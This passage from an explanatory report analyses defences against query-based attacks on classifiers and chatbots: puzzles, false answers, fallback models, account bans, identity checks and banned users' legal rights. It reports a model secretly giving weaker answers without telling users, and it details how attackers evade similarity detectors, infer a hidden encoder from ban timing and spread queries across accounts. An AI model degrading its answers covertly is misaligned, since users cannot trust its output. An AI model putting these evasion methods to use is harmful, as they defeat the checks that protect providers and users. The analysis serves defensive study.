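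With the puzzles, an ordinary user's 9,000 queries on CIFAR-10 took 182 seconds instead of 148. An attacker who copied the model by sending 9,000 pictures from a different collection needed 23,921 seconds, about 160 times as long as without them. But the MixMatch attack, which uses realistic pictures, needed only 163 seconds instead of 132 and produced the most accurate copy, at 91.7%.

The attacks remain practical even when slowed. The 23,921 seconds are less than seven hours, and an attacker who sent 30,000 queries obtained a copy with 87.8% accuracy in about a day. The "ordinary user" in the experiment sends only the kind of picture the classifier was trained on, so a customer with unusual photographs would probably get the harder puzzles meant for attackers. A slow computer also takes longer to solve them. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that an active defence either reduces accuracy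 for legitimate users or requires more effort from them.

Their main design also relies on each account's running total, which starts again with a new account. To deal with Sybil accounts, they propose setting the puzzle's difficulty from each query alone, but they leave testing this to later work. All their experiments concern copying a model. The puzzles might also become harder during a search for one adversarial example, because many of the queries lie near the border between two labels, where the committee would probably disagree.

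### Giving the attacker false answers

A false answer can send an attacker's search in the wrong direction. Researchers have studied this defense mainly against model copying, where false answers spoil the attacker's training data.

The simplest way to mislead the sender is to alter every answer slightly, for example by shifting the probabilities. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a later defence against copying, this gives little protection. The provider has to keep the changes small because honest customers receive the altered answers too, and small changes hardly affect an attacker who uses only the labels.

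*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) presents a more selective design. A detector first checks whether a query resembles the data the classifier is meant to handle. If it does, the real classifier answers. Otherwise, a separate "misinformation model" supplies an incorrect answer uncorrelated with the real one. Earlier defences distorted the real answers, so the distorted versions still contained information about the originals.

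False answers can still reveal the true label if they are correlated with it. Suppose a spam filter has two labels and the provider reverses every answer it gives to a suspect. An attacker who notices can reverse them back. If the provider instead reverses each answer at random with a probability of 30%, the attacker can send the same message 11 times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only about 8% of the time. Answers reversed with a probability of 50% reveal nothing about the true label, but half of them are still correct.

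The detector is another weak point. Dziedzic and colleagues object that the selective design assumes the provider knows in advance what attackers' unusual data look like. The MixMatch attack uses realistic pictures, which would probably pass as ordinary queries and receive correct answers.

Li and colleagues considered having Blacklight return misleading outputs but preferred rejection for two reasons. First, false answers require much more computation and record-keeping. To defeat the majority trick, for instance, the provider must give the same false answer whenever the attacker repeats a query, and a believable one for each near-copy. Second, the provider must avoid accidentally giving a real attack a valid answer. This is especially hard with filters, because they act on their answers. To mislead an attacker about a harmful message, a spam filter would have to deliver it.

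Misleading the sender can also harm innocent users. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a false positive rate of 0.1% produced about a million false flags, and each would now lead to a wrong answer. If the provider rejects a customer's query, the customer knows that something went wrong and can look for the answer elsewhere, but a customer who receives a wrong label may act on it, for example by opening a malicious file that the service has called harmless.

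### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5 with a safeguard against using the model to develop competing advanced models. The model would still answer such requests, but less capably and without notifying the user. A blog post by Willison (2026) preserves the original wording of the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. That wording lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it answers, and applying a small set of additional trained weights. Fortune reported that Anthropic estimated the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

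Researchers objected immediately. One of them, Lambert, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and give software developers a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

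Nobody outside the company could tell which answers belonged to the 0.03%, so a researcher with a poor result had to wonder whether the model or the safeguard was responsible. Secrecy therefore reduced trust among users whom the classifier had never flagged, a harm that laboratory tests of misleading outputs leave out.

### Blocking a request or passing it to a weaker model

According to the corrected version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when one of Fable 5's new classifiers fires in the chat apps, a less capable Opus model answers the request and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a block with a stated reason by default, but they can opt in to the same fallback. Anthropic's older classifiers against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it has deployed with all its recent frontier models, are blocking classifiers.

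Users of the apps can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If automatic switching is on, a conversation that moves to the Opus model stays there until the user switches back.

When a request is flagged, Anthropic falls back to a weaker model, which is Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. This limits the damage of a false positive, because an innocent user still gets an answer, often a good one. A malicious user gets less help than the stronger model would give. Anthropic can therefore use a much broader classifier than it could justify if it refused every flagged request. A fallback does not suit every kind of misuse, and Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning of Opus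 5 or Opus 5.5 without offering one.

Visible responses help attackers too. The refusal sent to a developer's software usually includes the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", so an attacker learns which classifier to work around. Anthropic also tells users whose conversations keep falling back that editing the earlier message often helps. An attacker would do the same, and a provider can hardly tell honest users how to recover from a mistake without telling attackers as well.

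For developers who use the automatic fallback, Anthropic can remember for about an hour that a conversation fell back to the weaker model and send its later requests straight there. The stated purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would probably refuse again. This may also keep an attacker from repeatedly trying the stronger model, but only within that conversation, and the feature does not work for streamed answers.

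When an answer is streamed, a classifier may fire only after the user has received part of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

Innocent users can trigger a fallback with text they never wrote, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic calls the blocking on Fable 5 "intentionally broad" and does not recommend the model for professional biology research. Through its verification programmes, some security professionals and life-science organisations can use certain models with fewer restrictions, but they must first apply and pass an identity check.

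The table compares what each response reveals to an attacker with what it costs an innocent user.

| Response | What the attacker learns | What an innocent user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the query | Which query raised the flag | One answer, or most answers if the user's pictures are naturally alike |
| Limit the rate | Correct answers up to the limit, and the limit itself | Time; a large customer may be unable to use the service |
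| Charge for refusals or raise prices | The same as without the charge, but at a higher cost | Money, even when the flag was wrong |
| Set a puzzle | Correct answers, and from a harder puzzle, that the queries look unusual | Up to twice the usual time in tests; probably more with unusual data |
| Give a false answer | Little at first, but inputs with known labels can expose the deception | A correct answer, without knowing it |
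| Pass the request to a weaker model, with a notice | That a classifier fired, often which one, and the weaker model's answer | Some quality, with the chance to rephrase or go elsewhere |
| Weaken the answer secretly | Little, until someone compares results | Quality without warning, and confidence in other answers |

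## What an account ban costs an attacker

A ban withdraws one account's access to the classifier, but whoever was using that account can return through another. The case for banning therefore depends on how much it costs to return. It has four premises:

- the detector notices the attack before it succeeds;
- each detection ends an account;
- a new account costs the attacker something;
- the attacker cannot carry progress from one account to the next.

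If all four hold, bans stop the attack. The 2019 detector can flag a Boundary Attack at its 51st query, and an attacker who had to start again after every ban would never reach the 14,720 queries the attack needs. If progress carries over, bans only make the attack more expensive. Chen and colleagues argue for this weaker claim. They judge their defence by the number of accounts an attacker must create, and they count detections over the whole attack, as though each new account continued where the last one stopped.

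### Detections as a count of accounts

In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack triggered an average of 288 detections before it produced one adversarial example, and label-only NES triggered 6,377. Both figures equal the number of queries divided by 51, which is the most flags this detector can raise. The counts therefore measure the length of the attacks, not how well the detector copes with an attacker who is trying to hide.

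Chen and colleagues tested that separately with disguised queries, a method they call query blinding. Randomly changing the brightness did not help much, since NES still triggered the maximum possible 264 detections in 13,500 queries. An auto-encoder, here a neural network that redraws a picture, worked better. They trained it to produce versions that lie far apart but keep the same label. Combining it with NES was their most effective attack, which triggered only 97 of a possible 262 detections in 13,400 queries and succeeded in 76% of runs.

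The average of 97 leaves out the accounts used in failed runs. If a failed run uses as many accounts as a successful one, the attacker needs about 128 accounts per success. The difference is much larger for a hybrid attack, which sends 8,192 widely scattered variations of a picture, trains a private model on the answers and computes the adversarial example on that model. It triggered only 82 detections per run but succeeded in just 14% of runs, or about 586 accounts per success. Its target was also easier, because it aimed for the most likely wrong label instead of one chosen at random.

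These counts depend heavily on how the detector measures similarity. When Chen and colleagues replaced the encoder with plain pixel distance, the auto-encoder attack triggered 12 detections instead of 97. Training the classifier on adversarial examples from other models increased the Boundary Attack's detections from 288 to 391. However, it also raised the classifier's error rate on the ordinary pictures that innocent users submit from 7.8% to 14.6%.

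All these attacks met the first premise, because each triggered many detections before it succeeded. An adversarial example prepared entirely offline and a jailbreak that works on the first attempt do not meet it. In these cases, a ban may still prevent the attacker from reusing the account, but it comes too late to stop the first success.

### Waiting for more flags makes the attack cheaper

The attacker loses one account per detection only if the provider bans at the first flag. In the earlier example of a million accounts, that rule would ban about 632,000 innocent users. Waiting for ten flags would avoid nearly all of those mistakes if false flags were independent, but it would let the attacker keep each account about ten times as long. The 97 flags in the auto-encoder attack would then lead to only nine bans.

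The attacker's total cost is

total = query fees + detections × account price,

where the detections are those that lead to a ban. Chen and colleagues use Google Cloud Vision's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the 13,400 queries of the auto-encoder attack cost about $20. The table applies the formula to three attacks and three possible account prices.

| Attack and rule | Query fees | Accounts lost | Total at $0.10 an account | At $1 | At $15 |
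|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with auto-encoder, ban at first flag | $20 | 97 | $30 | $117 | $1,475 |
| NES with auto-encoder, ban at tenth flag | $20 | 9 | $21 | $29 | $155 |
| Boundary Attack, ban at first flag | $22 | 288 | $51 | $310 | $4,342 |
| Boundary Attack, ban at tenth flag | $22 | 28 | $25 | $50 | $442 |
| Unmodified NES, ban at first flag | $488 | 6,377 | $1,126 | $6,865 | $96,143 |
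| Unmodified NES, ban at tenth flag | $488 | 637 | $552 | $1,125 | $10,043 |

If accounts cost ten cents each, bans add about $10 to the cost of the auto-encoder attack under the strict rule and about $1 under the lenient one. Neither amount would deter someone who expects to earn anything from the result. At $15 an account, the strict rule is a serious obstacle, at least for an attacker who needs a new adversarial example for every picture. An attacker who needs only one, such as a spammer sending the same message to a million people, can spread the cost over all the recipients.

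Chen and colleagues give a higher estimate, about $1,500, for an attacker who stays on one account and avoids detection. They assume that the provider keeps each user's last 10,000 queries in a buffer and that the attacker knows in advance which 97 queries would be flagged. Before each of these, the attacker sends 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the earlier queries out of the buffer. The roughly 970,000 queries cost $1,455. If the provider instead keeps each query for 100 hours, the attacker must wait 97 times for the buffer to empty, which takes more than a year.

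The $1,500 is therefore the price of avoiding a ban rather than the cost of a ban, and an attacker would pay it only if replacing accounts cost more. The two strategies cost about the same when an account costs $15. Below that price, replacing accounts is cheaper, and the provider can't change this by storing more queries. A buffer ten times as long would raise the cost of staying on one account to nearly $15,000, but the price of a replacement account would stay the same.

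### What accounts sell for

Many online services require new users to enter a code sent to their phone. Vendors keep thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduces an index of daily prices for these codes, covering more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

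The 97 accounts for the auto-encoder attack would bring its total cost to about $498 at the Japanese price and $28 at the Russian price. An attacker can choose the cheapest country whose numbers the provider accepts, so high prices in Japan protect a provider only if it requires Japanese numbers. Even the most expensive platforms in the announcement had global average prices far below the Japanese price, at $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram.

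A working account can cost more than the listed price. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which platforms can recognise and block more easily than numbers on physical SIM cards. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would make each working account cost almost five times the listed price.

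These averages are for consumer platforms and cover only the phone check. Prices for complete accounts with AI providers are harder to establish. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by the sign-in software company Okta, describes a vendor who offered a new account with an AI video service for $40. The vendor turned out to be a known fraud, so the $40 is only an asking price.

Many buyers do not need an account of their own, because resellers open or acquire many accounts and forward customers' requests through them. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that customers can often buy access through resellers for a tenth of the official price. One reseller in Okta's report, Poison Claude, said it sent each request to an account in its pool without showing the customer which one. Its server briefly exposed a user count of 881.

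A reseller undermines bans by routing customers' queries through a shared pool of accounts. An attacker loses nothing personally when the provider closes one, because the reseller can send the next request through another. Each account also mixes queries from many customers, so its count of flags no longer describes any one person. An attacker's queries may be spread too thinly across the accounts to raise flags, while a customer with innocent questions may lose service because of someone else's.

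Free credit for new accounts reduces what a ban costs an attacker. Poison Claude said it could sell cheaply because it used bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new customers of its cloud service. If a provider gives each new account more credit than the account costs to open, a banned user profits by opening another.

### Checks at sign-up

To make a ban a greater setback for an attacker, a provider has to make new accounts harder to get. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, survey ways to do this in peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers connect directly to one another. Some methods test whether each supposed user has resources of their own, such as a separate network address, the computing power to solve a puzzle, or a human's ability to read distorted letters. Mohaisen and Kim conclude that these tests only make the attack harder. An attacker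 who controls many hijacked computers has plenty of addresses and computing power, and can post the distorted letters on another website for its visitors to solve. They call certification by a central authority potentially the only method that can eliminate Sybil accounts.

A payment check requires a card or a fee. Requiring a card works well against casual attackers because most people have only a few, but *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of ChinaTalk's findings, lists credit card theft among the illegal methods that may supply this market. A non-refundable fee sets a minimum price for new accounts. If a provider charged $15 per account, the auto-encoder attack would cost $1,455 in fees alone under the strict rule in the table, regardless of the price of phone numbers. Honest customers would also have to pay the fee, and people without a bank card might be unable to join.

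Okta reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would check the identity of users behind some new accounts through a company called Persona. Users have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. If the provider also checks whether the same document or face has appeared before, a ban applies to the person and not just to the account. The attacker then needs another person's identity each time they come back, and identities are much harder to get in bulk than phone numbers.

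*SecuritySnack*, a note by the security company DomainTools, describes sellers of older accounts and of accounts that have already passed an identity check. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* adds that this trade may exploit people who provide their biometric data. Identity checks probably still raise the price of an account considerably, but neither source gives a price for a verified account with an AI provider, so the size of the increase is unclear.

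Passkeys are a less intrusive option. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device and replaces the password. Okta says it has not yet seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, and it recommends that AI providers require them. However, Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may have had no reason to use passkeys while most services did not require them. Okta itself says that requiring passkeys would make mass registration uneconomic but would not stop a determined person from opening another account.

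These checks mostly burden honest users, who far outnumber attackers. A phone check excludes people without a number of their own. An identity check excludes people without valid documents or a working camera, and it lets the provider or its contractor connect a legal name to everything the user asks. This could discourage someone from asking about an illness or a legal problem, and a data breach would expose far more than an email address. An identity check might be justified for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but hardly for a classifier that labels holiday photographs.

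A provider can limit the burden by checking the identity of only some users. ChinaTalk describes Anthropic's checks as selective, triggered by particular uses or warning signs on an account. Most users never have to show a document, but a false positive leads to a demand for one. In the example with a 0.1% false positive rate, a provider that requested identification after five flags would request it from about 3,640 innocent users. This would harm them much less than a ban, and it would give the provider information that further flags could not.

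None of these checks affects an attacker who takes over an existing account. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a trade in stolen session tokens and access keys for AI services, which malware takes from people's computers. A session token is data that keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies it can often avoid the password check. If the account is banned, the victim loses access and the attacker loses only what they paid for the token. Strict sign-up checks might increase this trade, because they make a genuine user's account more valuable.

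### Progress that survives a ban

Li and colleagues object to bans because attackers can easily share partial results across accounts. In an attack on an image classifier, the partial result is the current picture and perhaps a few settings. These are stored on the attacker's own computer, so the next account can send the next variation immediately. For a chatbot, the partial result may be wording that has already evaded the safeguard classifier, and a ban doesn't make that wording less effective from another account.

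The objection refutes the claim that bans stop an attack, but not the claim that they increase the resources it requires, because the count of 97 already assumes that progress carries over. Those extra resources hardly matter, though, to the attacker Li and colleagues consider, who has many accounts and can submit millions of queries.

An organised attacker can avoid bans by the 2019 detector entirely. The detector cannot flag an account before its 51st query, so an attacker could complete an average Boundary Attack without a single flag by sending 50 queries from each of 295 accounts. The attacker would otherwise lose 288 accounts, but this way keeps all 295 and can use them to attack another picture once the provider has discarded the old queries. The attacker then pays for accounts only once, about $295 at $1 each, instead of for every adversarial example.

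A shared memory such as Blacklight's closes this gap, and attackers would lose far more accounts to bans. At its measured coverage of 68.8%, Blacklight would flag about 10,100 of the 14,720 queries in a Boundary Attack. Even if the provider waited for ten flags before each ban, the attacker would lose about 1,000 accounts, compared with 28 under the 2019 detector. Customers whose pictures are naturally alike would also reach ten flags much faster, so the provider would need to check for them before banning an account. Rejecting flagged queries stopped every Boundary Attack in the tests, so if the provider already did this, bans would add little protection against that attack.

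### What a ban reveals about the detector

A ban also gives the attacker information to use with a new account. The 2019 detector depends on a secret encoder. Someone who knew how the encoder measured similarity could design queries that the detector treats as different but the classifier labels the same. No one outside the company can query the encoder directly, but an attacker can learn about it from when an account is banned.

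In the simplest test, the attacker opens an account, sends 51 pictures and checks whether the account is banned. The result shows whether the last picture was too similar to the others, which is one bit of information (the answer to a yes-or-no question). Chen and colleagues calculate a more efficient method, in which the attacker sends 50 pictures and then more, each with about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering a ban, until the account is banned. The number of pictures the account survives reveals an average of 5.6 bits, and the method uses about 68 queries and one account.

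Chen and colleagues expect that an attacker would still need thousands of accounts to learn enough, so they consider the method unlikely to work. That judgement depends on the price of accounts. At ten cents each, 5,000 accounts would cost $500 and their queries another $510, and the attacker would get about 28,000 bits in total. They did not test whether that would be enough to build a useful copy of the encoder.

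Delaying a ban makes its timing less informative. Suppose the provider closes a flagged account only when its query count reaches the next power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256. If no user sends more than 2²⁰ queries (about a million), a ban can occur at no more than 21 moments, so each ban reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits.

In return, the attacker can use each account for longer, up to twice as long. A Boundary Attack that raises a flag at query 51 would run until query 64 on each account and need about 230 accounts instead of 288. The auto-encoder attack raises a flag every 138 queries on average. If every flag came at exactly query 138, each account would last until query 256, and the attack would need about 52 accounts instead of 97.

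Chen and colleagues also propose a finer schedule, with bans at queries 55, 60.5, 66.55 and so on, each 1.1 times the last and rounded to a whole query. This gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, so the auto-encoder attack would still need about 88 accounts. Each ban could reveal at most about 6.7 bits. Because this limit is higher than the 5.6 bits estimated for an immediate ban, it does not show that the schedule helps.

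It does not show that the schedule makes things worse either, because the two numbers measure different things. An attacker learns 5.6 bits with a method that gets the most from each query, while 6.7 bits is an upper limit for any method. Without a delay, a ban could come at almost any of the million queries, so the same kind of limit would be about 20 bits. An attacker who has few accounts but can easily make many queries could get closer to that limit by making each picture less likely to trigger the ban. The finer schedule may therefore help against that attacker, but Chen and colleagues did not test either schedule experimentally.

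### Bans in a safety case for chatbots

Someone trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot loses time as well as money when their account is banned. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could include that time in an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical company and "novice actors", people with little relevant expertise and less than $30,000 to spend.

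If a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, the company temporarily suspends the account. If the user continues, the company sends a warning and then bans the account. In serious enough cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks at sign-up are meant to make it hard to open another account and to make any attempt look suspicious.

The company measures the effect of these bans separately from its other safeguards. In the main test, it pays a group of testers, called a red team, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, but leaves their account open. Testers who kept losing access would spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results would vary more. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the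 identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use, which would presumably include buying a stolen identity.

The time goes into the equation

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q).

Here p_before(t) is the chance that someone causes harm after working for time t with an unprotected model, and p_after(t) is the same chance with the safeguards in place. Q is the number of useful requests the person makes per day with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, including time lost to bans. With the safeguards, the person reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) later. To estimate the yearly risk, Clymer and colleagues combine p_after(t) with the number of attempts, the damage from a success and the time people are willing to spend. Bans reduce the risk only to the extent that some people give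 up before finishing.

The delay that bans cause depends heavily on how long it takes to replace an account. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the classifiers takes two hours per request, that adds 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour working days. If the attacker also loses 12 accounts and needs five hours to replace each one, the bans add another 7.5 days, for a total of 42.5. But if buying a replacement takes 15 minutes, the 12 bans add only three hours.

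Clymer and colleagues do not measure how long a ban delays an attacker, and they describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In their simulation, the safeguards suddenly fail because someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer almost any question. The risk takes three months to exceed the permitted level, longer than the one month the company allows itself to respond. Because the simulation assumes the safeguards have stopped working altogether, this result tests the speed of the company's response rather than the value of bans.

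The model suggests how bans and other measures can support each other. The hypothetical company retrains its classifiers every day on jailbreaks it has discovered. If a ban keeps an attacker away for two days, the method that worked before may no longer work when they return. The attacker then loses some progress, which makes even a short delay more useful. The approach is weakest where a few answers would be enough to cause serious harm, because the attacker may have them before the company bans anyone.

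### Do banned users come back?

The clearest evidence of how attackers of AI services evade bans comes from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that in February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that these firms used resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One such network controlled more than 20,000 accounts, either at once or over time, but Anthropic does not say how many of these it had banned.

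These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they concern copying a model rather than evading a classifier. If the totals are right, each account sent an average of about 670 queries. Even at $15 an account, 24,000 accounts would have cost $360,000, or a little over two cents a query. An individual could hardly afford that, but a company that trains its own large models could, so bans may deter individuals while having almost no effect on the best-funded attackers.

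Social networks have a longer record of banning fake accounts. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, built a detector for Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. Renren used it to find and ban about 100,000 fake accounts between August 2010 and February 2011, and had banned another 560,000 since 2008 using older methods. Marketing software that created and managed such accounts sold for as little as $37. Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021, according to a figure cited in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025).

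Bans did not end the supply of fake accounts, but these figures don't measure how many banned users returned. A thousand new fake accounts might belong to one persistent spammer or to a thousand newcomers. Sign-up attempts don't measure returning users either. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with one AI video company over about three years, from 251 network addresses. Many of those attempts may have failed, and free trials also attract people who were never banned.

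Banned users can return, as did the person responsible for the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, who had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Individual cases don't show how often this happens. To estimate a rate, a provider would have to link new accounts to banned ones, and it would miss the users who were best at hiding the connection. It could better estimate the effect of bans by randomly assigning low-risk attackers to either a ban or a milder restriction, then comparing how much similar attack traffic appeared across the whole service afterwards. Unlike a count of new accounts, that comparison would include attackers who gave up.

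## The rights of a banned user and the correction of mistakes

Providers sometimes ban users who never attacked anything. Whether these users can get their accounts back depends on the contract they accepted at sign-up and on how far the law where they live restricts that contract.

### What the contract allows

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, let the company suspend or terminate access if the user broke the rules, if the law requires it, or if the user's activity "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. The terms guarantee advance notice only for accounts that have been inactive for over a year. Anyone who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can appeal to its support team. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for American users, allow suspension at any time without notice if Anthropic believes that the user has broken the terms. A subscriber who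 loses access for a violation gets no refund.

These conditions are easy to meet. In the earlier example, an account with at least five flags had a 2.7% chance of belonging to an attacker. Nobody could honestly believe in a breach on that evidence, but the account would still meet OpenAI's third ground, which requires only that it "could" cause harm. Both companies also hold users responsible for all activity on their accounts, so someone whose access key was stolen may have no defence under the contract, even if they can prove that they sent none of the queries.

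The European versions are stricter on providers. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* list the same grounds but require the company to act "reasonably and objectively". A provider that banned users at the first flag would have trouble defending itself under this standard, because its own false positive rate would show that the evidence was weak. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to warn users before terminating an account so that they can export their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate or unlawful, or continued access would cause damage. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area allows termination without notice for a "material" breach, for a legal reason, or for a security reason that leaves no time to give notice.

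Much of the difference comes from EU consumer law. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a person banned for violating the usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete their account. They must also log in to reach the appeal form.

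### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on companies that transmit or store other people's information. It has applied in full since February 2024, and the duties it imposes depend on the kind of service.

| Kind of service | What it owes a user whose access it restricts |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary service, including a search engine | Clear terms, applied diligently, objectively and proportionately |
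| Hosting service, which stores information at a user's request | Also a statement of reasons |
| Online platform, which also spreads that information to the public | Also an internal complaint procedure and access to outside dispute settlement |

The user must receive a statement of reasons no later than when the restriction begins. It sets out what the provider has restricted and for how long, the facts behind the decision, whether the provider used automation to detect the content or make the decision, which rule the user broke, and how to contest the decision. A notice containing only "You violated our usage policy" is insufficient because it leaves out most of this information.

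On an online platform, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, which may not be fully automated. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, usually for no more than a nominal fee. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision does not bind the platform. The user can still go to court and claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. Small companies are mostly exempt from the platform duties.

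The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intent. Most query attacks fall outside this rule because the pictures they use are legal. The criteria are still a sensible guide to a proportionate ban, and the share of illegal items resembles a count of flags per thousand queries.

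### Whether a classifier service is a hosting service

An ordinary image classifier probably isn't a hosting service. The customer sends a picture to get a label, not to have the picture stored. If the provider keeps a fingerprint of the picture to detect attacks, it does so for its own purposes. A customer banned from such a service would therefore have no right under the DSA to be told why.

An email service is different because it stores messages for its users. If someone opens a mailbox to test which messages get past the spam filter and the provider closes it, the provider would normally owe that person a statement of reasons. Deceptive high-volume commercial content is exempt from this rule, so most real spammers would not receive one.

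Chatbots are harder to classify. They store conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting. Some also let users publish a conversation or a customised chatbot, which looks like an online platform, unless the feature is minor and purely ancillary. But their main product is the answers that the provider's own model generates, and storage is secondary. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA and others do not. This doesn't settle what happens when a ban closes the whole account, including the parts that the DSA covers.

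A provider could also argue that it owes the user no reasons, because the duty to give them applies to restrictions based on information the user provided and it banned the user for conduct. No single picture in a Boundary Attack breaks any rule, which supports this argument. But the attack consists entirely of information the user provided, so the duty probably applies, although the wording leaves room for dispute.

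In the most important recent decision, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes its own answers could be a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it could, because the law should look at what a service does. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

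Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists the additional duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. None of them gives a banned user a right to reasons or an appeal, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply. In December 2026, a banned ChatGPT user's claim to reasons will therefore still depend on whether the account counts as hosting. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

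### Decisions taken by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every provider that handles personal data, whether or not it hosts anything. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A provider may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can contest the decision, state their own view and demand that a human intervene.

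A provider can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve automated bans without reviewing them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that an automated credit score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A classifier's score could also count as a decision if reviewers nearly always followed it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

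Whether a ban affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply depends on what they used the account for. The Uber drivers lost their income. Someone who used a chatbot to plan holidays can easily switch to another, so Article 22 probably doesn't protect them. A freelance programmer with months of work stored in the account has a much stronger case.

### Notice to business users

A separate EU regulation, often called the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, protects companies that reach consumers through an intermediary, such as traders on an online marketplace. The intermediary must give specific reasons when it suspends a company's account and, in most cases, 30 days' notice before it ends the service altogether. A store that offers customised chatbots to consumers might fall under this regulation. The regulation does not protect a company that builds a classifier into its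 own app, because the classifier's provider doesn't connect the company with its customers. Most businesses that use classifiers can therefore rely only on their contract.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of the P2B Regulation and rewording Article 22. Both rules remain in force in December 2026 as described here, unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments have adopted the changes and the new text has begun to apply.

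### The position in the United States

No general American law requires a provider to explain a ban or hear an appeal. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that remove material or users in good faith, but it is less clear how far this protection covers a company that cuts off access to its own AI model.

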